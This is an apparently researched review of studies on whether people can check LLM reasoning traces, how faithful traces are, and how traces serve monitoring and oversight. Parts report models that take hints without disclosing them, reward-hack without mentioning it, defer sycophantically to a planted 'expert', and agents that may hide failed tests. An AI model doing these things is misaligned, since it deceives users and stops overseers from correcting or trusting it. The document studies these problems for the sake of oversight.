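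Participants' confidence matched their performance less well. When asked which layout made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 chose plans, 15 chose subproblems and four chose step-by-step text. Plans and subproblems also had the most false alarms. Readers may feel surer of a judgment when the text is divided into visible parts, even if the parts don't help them judge.

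The students leaned towards verifying in every layout, and their willingness to do so varied little. On a scale from 1 (would definitely verify) to 5 (would not verify), the averages were 1.84 for direct answers, 2.44 for step-by-step text, 2.46 for subproblems and 2.64 for plans. Lim and colleagues warn that preferred layouts combine high trust with a low willingness to verify, but plans and step-by-step text differed by only 0.2 points, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. Step-by-step text had the highest average for reliance, at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for plans. The researchers planted errors only in the error task, so the traces in this part were correct and relying on them was reasonable.

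On the structural questions, readers agreed little about what matters in a trace. Lim and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is at chance level. For the step that led most directly to the answer, alpha ranged from 0.11 for recipes to 0.37 for majority votes. Recipes also had the highest share of readers who saw a change of direction in the reasoning, at 64%. Headings and stages can thus make a text look organised without showing readers which step the answer depends on. But the researchers counted any named step as a recognised change, so the share can include readers who saw a change in a straightforward calculation.

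### Letting readers move through the steps

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked whether people check the same reasoning better when they can control how it appears. They analysed results from 125 of the 129 undergraduates they recruited, excluding four whose average times were very short or very long. Each student used one of four interfaces to review ten solutions to school arithmetic problems, each four to seven steps long. Nine solutions contained an error, each of a different type, such as a mixed-up unit, an invented fact or a missing step.

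The first interface was plain text. The second showed one step at a time, with coloured numbers and buttons for moving back and forth. The third presented the solution as simplified program code that the reader could step through while watching the values change. The fourth showed a graph, with boxes for quantities and arrows for the operations that connect them. The three interactive versions also kept the problem in view beside a short summary of its key numbers.

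| Interface | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Readers of all three interactive versions did better than plain-text readers at judging solutions and identifying the faulty step, by statistically significant margins. The differences among the three versions were too small to rank them. The effect sizes imply that a randomly chosen graph reader would judge more solutions correctly than a randomly chosen plain-text reader about three-quarters of the time, with ties split evenly.

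The first column of results needs careful interpretation because nine in ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked everything as wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average of any group. An interface could therefore raise scores just by making students more suspicious. With only one correct solution per student, the study provides little information about false alarms and can't separate students' ability to spot errors from a tendency to mark solutions wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say a balanced set would have needed 18 problems, which they thought would tire the students.

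The step-identification scores are stronger evidence, because being generally suspicious doesn't help a reader find which of four to seven steps is wrong. On this measure, students scored 19 points higher with the graph than with plain text, but it is unclear which feature produced the gain. Besides interactive controls, the interactive groups had coloured numbers and a summary of the key quantities, which the plain-text group lacked. A list of the quantities in a word problem makes checking easier, because the reader can compare each number in the solution with it. Putting the same list beside plain text would show how much the buttons and graphs add.

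Time per problem differed little between groups. The fastest group took about seven seconds less than the slowest, while individual times had standard deviations of around 40 seconds. No pair of groups differed significantly. Zhou and colleagues report a significant overall difference in time, but they print the same test statistic and p-value for judgments, step identification and time, so at least some of these entries are almost certainly copying errors. The comparisons between pairs of interfaces have their own, different statistics.

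The researchers also found no significant difference between interfaces for any single type of error, which they interpret as a sign that the benefit applies to errors generally. But each student saw each type only once, so there were only about 30 judgments per interface and type. That is too few to show whether a graph helps as much with missing steps as with wrong sums.

The problems come from a collection for schoolchildren, so these undergraduates could have solved them. Even so, the plain-text readers misjudged more than a quarter of the solutions, spending about a minute on each. They probably followed the text more often than they redid the calculations.

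### Responses of different lengths

A longer explanation gives a reader more to check, but it also takes more time and attention. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off with 24 people who worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and technology. Each person judged 15 GPT-5 responses to items based on the Watson–Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them equally into short, medium and long groups.

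Seven of the 15 responses were wrong because the researchers had reversed the yes-or-no conclusion and left the analysis intact. In the example they print, GPT-5 explained why an argument did not need an assumption about the history of free speech, then concluded that the assumption was unnecessary. An altered version would keep that explanation but conclude that the assumption was necessary, so a careful reader could catch the error by comparing the last line with the rest.

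Readers often failed to do so. The estimates below come from a regression, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Length of response | Wrong responses rejected | Correct responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

These estimates imply a sensitivity (d′) of about −0.1 for short responses, 1.0 for medium ones and 0.3 for long ones. Readers of the short responses accepted right and wrong conclusions at about the same rate. Readers of the medium-length responses seem to have been much better at telling them apart, and Friedman and colleagues suggest that this length gave people enough information without overwhelming them.

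The design can't support much confidence in that explanation. The researchers did not write the same response at three lengths, so each response appeared at only one length. With seven wrong responses in three groups, at least one group had no more than two. The result would look the same if the contradiction was unusually easy to see in a couple of the medium responses. The regression allowed for differences between questions, but with so few wrong responses it can't separate the effect of length from the difficulty of particular responses. As the researchers describe it, the regression also made no allowance for differences between people, so the intervals may be too narrow.

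The low detection rates are more interesting than the differences between lengths. Some participants described what had gone wrong, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end", but Friedman and colleagues report that people generally still accepted the conclusion. Sun and colleagues may have found the reverse, with people accepting a correct answer despite a flawed rationale. In both cases, readers seem to treat the answer as the main claim and the reasoning as background.

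The long responses in this experiment were also short compared with typical reasoning-model traces. R1's trace for the simple question about Gilbert Collard was more than twice as long as the longest of them.

### Navigating a raw trace

*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used raw traces from DeepSeek-R1. Eighteen people each read three traces, one as scrolling text and two as interactive diagrams. The problems were a school arithmetic question, a logic puzzle and a reading question that required subtracting 1410 from 1422. The researchers varied the order and which trace appeared in which display, and compared each person's results across displays.

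To build the diagrams, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the steps of each trace into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, rechecking it and settling on an answer. It also summarized every phase and smaller stage. One diagram filled the screen with a block for each phase, and the other arranged the phases along a timeline. In both, readers could click through from the summaries to R1's exact words.

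The diagrams made the overall shape of a trace easier to see. Two researchers graded participants' descriptions of R1's strategy from 0 to 2, without knowing which display each participant had used. The median grade was 1.5 with either diagram and 1 with the raw text. Participants also estimated what share of the trace R1 had spent on rechecking. The median estimate was off by 14.6 percentage points with the raw text and 0.3 points with either diagram, but the diagrams displayed the share, so participants only had to copy it.

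On the harder question of when R1 became confident of its answer, 13 of 18 people were right with the block diagram, 11 with the raw text and eight with the timeline. These differences are small, and participants took about the same time with all three formats.

People found the diagrams less tiring than the raw text. Median workload on the 0–100 scale was 20.5 for raw text, 15 for the timeline and 12.5 for the blocks, but only the difference between the blocks and the text was significant. Seventeen of the 18 participants preferred one of the diagrams, and one described the raw trace as "a book without chapters". Even the raw text's score of 20.5 is low, given that Bhambri and colleagues' participants found this kind of text very tiring, though they rated it on a different scale. Felder and colleagues gave people a tutorial and specific questions to answer, which may have made a long text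 feel more manageable.

The study can't show whether diagrams help people find mistakes. The researchers planted no errors, and participants could check the subtraction without reading the trace. They were almost always right about whether R1's final answer was correct (17 of 18 with raw text, 16 with the timeline and 17 with the blocks).

Readers did notice repetition. In each condition, 14 or 15 of the 18 reported unnecessary steps, and rechecking indeed made up 65% of the steps in the arithmetic trace and 88% in the trace for the reading question. A diagram that separates the first solution from the rechecking could save people a lot of reading when they look for errors. But it could also encourage them to skip the rechecking, where a model may change a right answer into a wrong one.

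### Checking thousands of words

Results on finding errors in short texts may not apply to long traces. Felder and colleagues cite a small model distilled from R1 that used an average of more than 15,000 tokens on mathematical questions. That is roughly 11,000 words, which would take about 45 minutes to read at 250 words per minute, before any checking. The students in the study of interactive interfaces spent about one minute on each solution.

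Longer traces also lead to more false alarms. A reader who wrongly suspects 2% of sound steps would raise a false alarm on about 8% of correct four-step traces and about 87% of correct 100-step traces. The 8% happens to match the rate for step-by-step text in the six-layout study. Real readers would not make independent mistakes at a constant rate, and they would probably become less attentive as they read, which would reduce false alarms but also make them miss more real errors.

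Many errors in a raw trace don't affect the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which uses language models to label the steps in traces and the connections between them, concludes that reasoning models seldom use their faulty steps to derive the final answer. Often the model tries something, gets it wrong and abandons it. The result held when the researchers relabelled R1's traces on competition mathematics with a different model, although gpt-oss used a relatively large share of its faulty steps on the same kind of problem. A person who rejects an answer because the trace contains a mistake would therefore often reject a correct one.

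Lim and colleagues planted one mistake in an otherwise clean line of reasoning, and nearly all the readers who located a fault thought it changed the answer. In a raw trace, by contrast, the reader has to find the mistake and then work out whether anything later depends on it. Planted errors may also be easier to spot. Roytburg and colleagues found this when they tested small models as checkers, and the same may be true of people, but the human studies did not compare planted errors with natural ones.

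The type of error also affects whether people find it. Lim and colleagues planted wrong calculations and false premises, which both appear in the text. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and six models on flawed reasoning about images and found that both groups had more trouble spotting missing premises than contradictions or invented details. To notice a missing premise, a reader has to reconstruct the argument, because there is no faulty sentence to find.

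Structure and interaction may therefore help readers in different ways as traces get longer. In a solution with five steps, colours and summaries help readers compare numbers. In a trace with hundreds of steps, they would mainly help by guiding readers to the few passages that produced the answer, which another program would have to identify. If Gemini's summary of a phase leaves out the faulty step, the reader has to notice an omission, which is the hardest kind of error to see. Felder and colleagues reduce this risk by linking every summary to the original text, though this helps only readers who follow the links.

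Some people read reasoning traces for errors. In a preliminary study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing such errors, eight of nine experienced users said they reviewed traces sometimes or often. The researchers chose people who were very familiar with reasoning models, so this doesn't show how common the habit is. They also had the nine users look for faulty steps in an example trace to learn what the tool should do. That was enough to guide the tool's design, but one example and nine readers are too few to estimate how many errors people catch.

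A more direct test would use natural mistakes from a reasoning model, mixed with correct answers at a realistic rate. Readers would see either the raw trace or a diagram of it, and say whether the answer was wrong and, if so, which step caused the mistake. The problems would have to be too hard for readers to solve alone, as in Palod and colleagues' study.

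## Whether readers can tell what the model actually relied on

A reader can see how each sentence in a trace supports the next and still be wrong about how the model reached its answer. Understanding the process means knowing what the answer depended on, well enough to predict what the model would have answered if a fact, a hint or a step had been different.

In the invented trace about the coat, a reader can see that the £80 answer follows from the sentence about equal changes cancelling. But finding out whether the model would have answered £80 without that sentence requires an experiment on the model.

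### Removing one sentence at a time

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, ran experiments of this kind and then had people guess the results. They collected 30 traces, one from DeepSeek-R1 and one from Qwen3-32B for each of 15 school arithmetic problems, all of which both models solved. They split the traces into sentences and picked a target sentence. Then they deleted one earlier sentence, left the rest in place and had the model write the target sentence again. If the new sentence differed in meaning, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause of the target:

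s_c → s_t if and only if M(q, s_1 … s_{t−1}) ≉ M(q, s_1 … s_{t−1} without s_c)

Here s_c is the deleted sentence, s_t is the target, q is the problem and M is the next sentence the model writes. The researchers turned off the randomness in the model's word choice so that only the deletion could change the output. A language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were on a ten-point scale. The researchers used only clear cases, rated 2 or lower or 8 or higher, and agreed with all 200 judgments they checked by hand. They only deleted sentences, so the study doesn't show what changing a number or reversing a claim would do.

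The researchers turned the results into multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a problem and the trace up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Exactly one of the four was a cause of the target. As a hint, participants saw how the target would begin if the causal sentence were missing.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the problem asks for his weekly distance. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options are:

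- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The hint is "So first, maybe I should find ...".

The correct answer is C. Without that line, the model began to plan a calculation instead of restating the length of a sprint. B is tempting because it is the only option that contains the length, but the model could still read the length in the problem, and deleting B did not change the target. It is hard to see why C mattered and D did not, since D looks like the more natural lead-in to a list of facts.

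Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 such questions. They were paid about £11 an hour, with bonuses for the top scorers. On average they got 29.0% right, compared with 25% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, and people who spent longer on a question were no more likely to get it right.

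Participants agreed much more often than they were right. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same option, and that option was correct on 10 of the 25 (40%). The abstract gives 42%, but no whole number of questions out of 25 produces that percentage, so the 40% in the body of the paper is more credible. Someone guessing at random on each question would get at least 10 of 25 right about 7% of the time.

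### Why sensible choices were often wrong

Levy and colleagues call the readers' consensus a "shared illusion", but some of their other questions suggest that readers judged the argument reasonably and that the experiment measured something else.

In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many. In the target sentence, the model calculates Charleston's number as 4 times 20. Most people chose the earlier sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The calculation does use that fact, but the model had repeated it just before the target, so deleting one copy made no difference. The correct answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep", although that fact also appeared in the problem and elsewhere in the trace. A reader couldn't have found the answer by looking for a fact that occurs only once.

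The experiment also tests for changes in the next sentence, which can change even when the final answer stays the same. In a problem about dance classes, the model divided 16 by 4 to find a quarter of 16. After the researchers deleted the sentence announcing this calculation, the model started to multiply by 0.25 instead. They counted this as a different step, though both calculations give 4. Both models could solve all these problems easily, so many of the causes may have affected only the order or wording of the work.

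Turning off random sampling may also have exaggerated small effects. If two possible next sentences are almost equally probable, a trivial deletion can switch the model from one to the other. Sampling many times with and without each sentence would show how much deleting it changes the probabilities.

These points limit what the 29% shows about reading a trace to understand an answer, but they do not fully explain the low scores. The instructions told participants exactly what to predict, and the hint showed them how the target would change, yet they could not tell which sentences shaped the model's next one.

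Readers also scored higher on R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen3's (20.9%). Their Qwen3 score was worse than guessing, which suggests that their intuitions led them away from the right sentence. But there were only about 25 questions per model, and everyone answered the same ones, so a few unusual questions could have produced much of the gap.

### Measuring a step by its effect on the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, defined a step's importance by its effect on the final answer. They used a quantity from reinforcement learning called advantage:

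A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the question and the trace so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the expected reward if the model continues from s, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward once it has written step a. In most of the analyses, the reward is 1 if the model reaches the same final answer as in the original trace and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is the probability of reaching that answer. To estimate it, the researchers stopped each trace after every step, had the model finish it 50 times and counted the answers.

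In one competition geometry problem, two steps in the model's reasoning read as the same kind of self-doubt but had different effects on the probability of its eventual answer. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again, which left the probability unchanged. In the second, it questioned the coordinates of point A, which exposed a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

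Steps like the second are rare. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 points. In their main test, 1.8% of steps qualified. Fifty attempts are too few to detect a 10-point change between two neighbouring steps, so the researchers pooled stretches of text where the probability stayed roughly level. When the probability climbs gradually, this method may wrongly credit a single step with the whole climb.

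In responses with correct final answers, expressions of doubt and self-checks were among the steps that most often affected the answer. Summaries may leave these steps out, as the summary of the Collard trace did. A summary that omits the step where the model found its error may be easier to follow, but it is a worse guide to how the model got its answer.

The researchers worked mainly with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with thinking mode turned off. These models wrote their solutions in the response itself, so most of the texts are not raw traces in the usual sense. The researchers repeated the work on raw traces only with the smallest model, where the share of consequential steps fell to about 0.5%.

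### How well model judges find the important steps

Du and colleagues then tested whether four Qwen language models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, could find the consequential steps by reading. No people took part. Each model was given the question, the reference answer, the full response and one step, and estimated the step's advantage on a scale from −1 to 1.

The researchers ranked the steps by these estimates and scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are consequential, and recall is the share of consequential steps that the judge flagged. A random ranking scores about 0.02, the share of steps that are consequential, and a perfect one scores 1. Because their own measurements contain sampling error, the researchers also tested how well half of their 50 attempts predicted the labels from the other half. This scored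 about 0.6, which is a practical upper limit for a judge's score.

The best judge scored 0.065 on problems from five mathematics benchmarks and 0.080 on problems from a sixth. Both scores are above chance but far below the ceiling.

The researchers next fine-tuned the same four models on steps whose effects they had already measured. The models they call critics learned to predict the probability of the final answer at each point, and the advantage was the change in that prediction from one point to the next. Fine-tuning helped much more on responses with a wrong final answer than on those with a correct one.

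| Fine-tuned critics on unseen problems from the same benchmarks | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Practical ceiling for the area | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Consequential steps among the top 0.5% flagged | 55–60% | 8–16% |

When a critic flagged one step in every 200, more than half of its flags were correct for wrong answers, which is close to the best the measurements allow, but most were incorrect for right answers. Du and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. A blunder may be easier to recognise than the step that led to a solution. The small models also often produced a wrong answer abruptly at the end, so the critics could do well just by flagging the last step.

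The researchers conclude that a step's importance is only partly recoverable from the text. This is supported by the fact that larger critics did little better than small ones, though more training examples might still help. There is also good reason to expect this limit, because advantage depends on how likely the model already was to reach its answer, and the trace doesn't include that information.

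A step can therefore be essential to an argument and have no advantage. Du and colleagues describe a model that evaluates a logical expression correctly every time. Each part of the calculation is necessary, so a reader who calls it important is right about the argument, but no part changes the odds of a correct answer because the model was already certain to reach it.

This also weakens another of the paper's claims. With thinking turned on, the share of responses that were likely at every step to end correctly rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues infer that these problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But a high probability at the start shows only that the model reliably gets the answer by writing a trace. It may still need the trace, just as a student who always gets long division right may still need to work it out on paper.

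Some of the information readers lack may be inside the model. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) defines a reasoning step as important if the model no longer reaches the correct answer without it. In tests on five models solving mathematics problems, the researchers could predict a step's importance from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They could not predict it accurately from the text alone, which is all that ordinary readers have.

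### Influences that models leave out

Sometimes the trace omits what determined the answer. Researchers test for this by asking a multiple-choice question, asking it again with an added hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and looking at the cases where the model switches to A. If the model doesn't mention the professor in its trace, the trace omits a real influence.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used this test on reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Further training on outcomes made the models mention hints somewhat more often, but the gain soon levelled off. Models trained in settings where they could get a high score by cheating learned to cheat, and in most of those settings they almost never mentioned it.

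Later studies found that traces mentioned hints much more often. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced an open model. The models referred to the hint in about 88% of their traces but in only 33% of their final answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) found a larger gap for GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. People who read only the answer would miss an influence that was visible in the trace, and readers of a summary might miss it too if the summariser left it out.

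The two sets of rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different models, hints and counting methods. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* counts traces by keyword, so it includes those where the model brought up the hint only to dismiss it. In *Lie to Me*, two automatic methods gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6% for the same traces.

Readers may not understand the role of a hint even when the reasoning mentions it. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, 100 posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. They chose posts where readers had clearly judged the poster to be in the wrong. When they added that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong, the model sided with the poster in 95 cases, up from 37. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%.

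In the example the researchers print, the model spent several paragraphs on the author's intentions and a friend's advice before it cited the expert and agreed. This trace would pass a hint test. But when the researchers restarted the model from any point in the trace, it almost always reached the same verdict. The verdict was nearly certain from the start, though a reader would naturally think that weighing the author's intentions had decided it.

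### Whether a trace counts as an explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue from findings like these that a trace can't be treated as an explanation of the model without further checks. They set three requirements: the reasoning must be sound, the answer must depend on the stated reasons, and the text must disclose all the relevant causes. Their test for the second is to replace a claim with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the claim was irrelevant to it.

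Barez and colleagues collect cases in which models fail each requirement. In one example, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, later uses the correct value of 13 without comment, and gets the right perimeter. Someone who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so the correction must have happened outside the text. In a 2023 study, Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. The models' accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and they never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. Barez and colleagues also estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on step-by-step reasoning treat it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

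Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an omission makes a trace incomplete but not unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of parts, so any account of it in ordinary language has to leave things out. They ran the hint test on three small chat models and found omissions in at least 80% of cases. In one of their other tests on the same traces, they replaced the whole trace with three dots, and in many settings this changed the model's answer in more than 20% of cases. In those cases, the answer depended on the trace even though the trace didn't mention the hint.

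Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces for each question to see whether any would mention the hint. For Google's Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts was close to 90%. They take this as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is compression. But if every question had the same chance, a mention in only 13% of single traces would produce that figure, since 1 − 0.87^16 is about 0.89. A person who reads one trace would usually see no mention of the hint. The other two models stayed below 50%, and more attempts made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or code.

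METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) treats the trace as a scratchpad that helps the model with memory and planning, and examines whether it contains enough information for a particular purpose. A comment on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* gives a reason to expect that it sometimes does. Taking a hint requires so little work that the model can do it in a single computation, without writing anything down. But a long chain of reasoning exceeds what the model can do in one computation, so it has to write intermediate results in the trace.

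The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a trace can give enough insight for a particular task without matching the internal computation step by step, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all traces are faithful. The two sides still disagree about how much a reader can reasonably infer from an untested trace.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) takes the most pessimistic view of what readers can learn from a trace. It compares a model to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The person needs the words on the board to continue, but the board doesn't record the thinking between them. For example, computing the Catalan number 42 requires the earlier terms 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, but the list doesn't reveal the rule that connects them.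 A program could even store every term with 10 added, and a reader would mistake the stored values for the real ones.

The point about missing rules applies to every trace. The private code is only a possibility, and there is some reason to expect models that learned from human writing to use words in their usual sense. In the geometry example, the model wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A, and it was.

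### What ratings of understanding can show

In the ratings study by Bhambri and colleagues, templated traces scored highest for helping readers understand the model's conclusion, and R1's raw traces scored lowest. A high rating can mean that readers saw how the facts they were given lead to the answer. That helps a student who wants to learn a method, or someone who wants an argument they can check.

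A high rating can't show that readers know why the model gave its answer. Readers don't see the evidence that would correct them, such as a hint the trace doesn't mention or the result of deleting a step. For the same reason, an explanation from a model that never saw R1's trace can rate well, as it did in the study by Palod and colleagues. A low rating doesn't show what the model relied on either. R1's meandering traces may contain more of the steps that mattered than the neat texts readers preferred.

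Very few studies have compared how well people think they understand a model with how well they actually do. The closest evidence comes from Levy and colleagues, who asked participants to rate how well they expected to do. These ratings were unrelated to participants' scores (a correlation of −0.09), but the scores were so close to chance that there was little to predict.

A better test would ask readers to predict the model's behavior as well as rate its trace. After a reader rates the trace about Gilbert Collard, the researcher could ask whether the model would still answer "general secretary" if the question did not use the singular "position", then change the wording and run the model many times to check. If readers who give high ratings also predict the result correctly more often, the ratings reflect some knowledge of the model. Otherwise, they measure only how well the text reads as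 an argument.

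## What the gap means for human oversight

Readers rate a reasoning trace highly when it works as an argument, but an overseer may need to learn something else from it, such as what influenced the model or whether it broke a rule. A user deciding whether to accept an answer needs to know if it is right. An expert auditing selected traces needs to know how the model reached its answer. A developer monitoring many agents, which are models that use tools such as a code editor or browser to carry out tasks, needs to find the few that misbehave.

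The user doesn't need the model's own reasoning. If a textbook proves the symmetry rule behind R1's integral, the proof is valid whether or not R1 used it. The auditor needs the trace itself because it is part of the evidence, but can tolerate untidy prose. Auditors with access to the model can also delete a sentence from the trace and rerun the model, as Levy and colleagues did. The developer has far more text than people can read and has to decide which parts a person should read.

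Someone who uses an agent for a long-running task has to judge a whole series of actions as well as the final result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model for such tasks after it failed in ways that the pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions and giving users more visibility and control.

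### How long the reading takes

Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of 190 studies estimated the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words per minute. The table applies that speed to three traces, assuming three-quarters of a word per token.

| Trace | Tokens | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 on the question about Gilbert Collard | about 430 | 320 | 1.3 minutes |
| Average for Tang and colleagues' model on problems that all five models solved | 6,368 | about 4,800 | 20 minutes |
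| A response that fills the 25,000 tokens OpenAI tells newcomers to reserve | 25,000 | 18,750 | 79 minutes |

These times are for reading straight through. Mathematics and code take longer to read, and checking them means going back over earlier steps. A user might read the trace about Collard, but few would spend more than an hour on the longest one to decide whether to believe a single answer.

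Auditors have more time but still can't read everything. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months (Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If all six read four hours a day for 80 working days, they would get through about 1,460 traces of 25,000 tokens.

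A developer's daily traffic can be much larger. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If a developer had that many tasks in one day, and each produced a trace of only 2,000 tokens, reading them all once would take about 5,700 hours, or a full day's work for some 700 people.

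Auditors therefore have to sample traces, and their sampling method affects what they can find. If one task in 1,000 involved a violation, 1,460 randomly chosen traces would contain one or two on average. A sample picked by an automated monitor would contain more, but only of the kinds the monitor can detect.

### Separate texts for models and readers

Bhambri and colleagues advise developers to "decouple" the two uses of a trace by training models on whatever text makes them most accurate and designing separate text for people. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that treating raw traces as thoughts gives people false confidence in a model's abilities and answers. On this view, showing users raw traces can do harm even if the traces help the model.

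Giving users a separate text is reasonable, since it can set out the arguments for and against an answer. But a text written for readers may be more persuasive without being more accurate, like the one-sided explanations in the exam-problem study.

Kambhampati and colleagues cite 1977 work by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson to note that people explain their reasoning afterwards to teach or convince a listener, and that such explanations may reveal little about how they actually reasoned. They believe the same caution applies to the summaries that some companies show users. Their argument therefore supports using separate explanations as teaching material, but not as records of what a model did.

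An auditor also needs the raw traces, so a developer who follows this advice would have to keep them. Kambhampati and colleagues treat tool calls separately because a command to delete a file has a meaning outside the model. An auditor can confirm that the file is gone, but it is harder to tell why the agent deleted it. The agent may have been clearing up temporary files or removing evidence of a failed test, and the trace might be the only text that shows which.

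### Readable traces as a safety resource

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for preserving readable reasoning traces, also called chains of thought. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They argue that a model that reasons in human language may reveal an intention to misbehave before it acts. They expect monitors to miss some misbehaviour, and recommend monitoring traces alongside other safety methods. Monitorability, the degree to which an overseer can detect a model's relevant behaviour from its trace, may be fragile, so they ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

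A company could leave raw traces alone, monitor them, and write separate explanations for users. Neither approach requires developers to train raw traces to satisfy readers. The two approaches conflict when a change would make a model more accurate but its traces less readable. DeepSeek faced that choice when its model mixed languages in its traces, and it accepted slightly lower accuracy to make them more readable. That decision had no benefit if traces matter only as a means to correct answers, but it may have been worthwhile if they also serve oversight.

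There is evidence that traces help with oversight. *Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) found that, in practical settings, monitors that read traces outperformed those that read only a model's actions. Longer traces were typically easier to monitor. The monitor in the paper's main results was another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rather than a person.

The readability that people rate differs from the monitorability that researchers measure. Length and repetition tire people, but a model monitor can use the extra text. Shortening raw traces to make them more pleasant to read might make them seem clearer to people while automated monitors detect less.

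Preserving monitorable traces also costs money. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The paper calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". A company that pays this tax when its competitors don't is at a disadvantage.

That problem became concrete when OpenAI built Astra with looped Transformers, an architecture that runs text through the same layers of a network repeatedly. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's own traces than about other companies following OpenAI and taking the technique further, until no person could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide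 standard for monitorability. Pachocki was a co-author of the paper by Korbak and colleagues.

### Summaries for users, raw traces for monitors

Several leading developers show users summaries of reasoning traces, and OpenAI has other models read the raw text. Besides preventing misuse, summaries may have a commercial purpose, because raw traces are good training material and publishing them helps competitors copy a company's models.

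A summary can omit the passage an overseer most needs. Suppose a 10,000-word trace includes one 20-word sentence saying that the model skipped a required test. A 250-word summary is only 2.5% as long as the trace, and a summariser instructed to explain how the model reached its result would probably leave that sentence out. The summary of the Collard trace lost R1's expressions of doubt in this way.

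No published study seems to have measured how often summaries drop passages that would change an overseer's decision. The rate matters because a clean summary may reassure people. If 2% of traces contain such a passage and summaries keep half of these passages, a clean summary lowers the chance that the trace contains one from 2% to about 1%. If summaries kept 95%, the chance would fall to about 0.1%.

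Unlike a summariser, a monitor has instructions to look for particular behaviour. In March 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review its internal coding agents after each session (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). The monitor examined the agents' reasoning and tool use, and passed suspicious cases to people.

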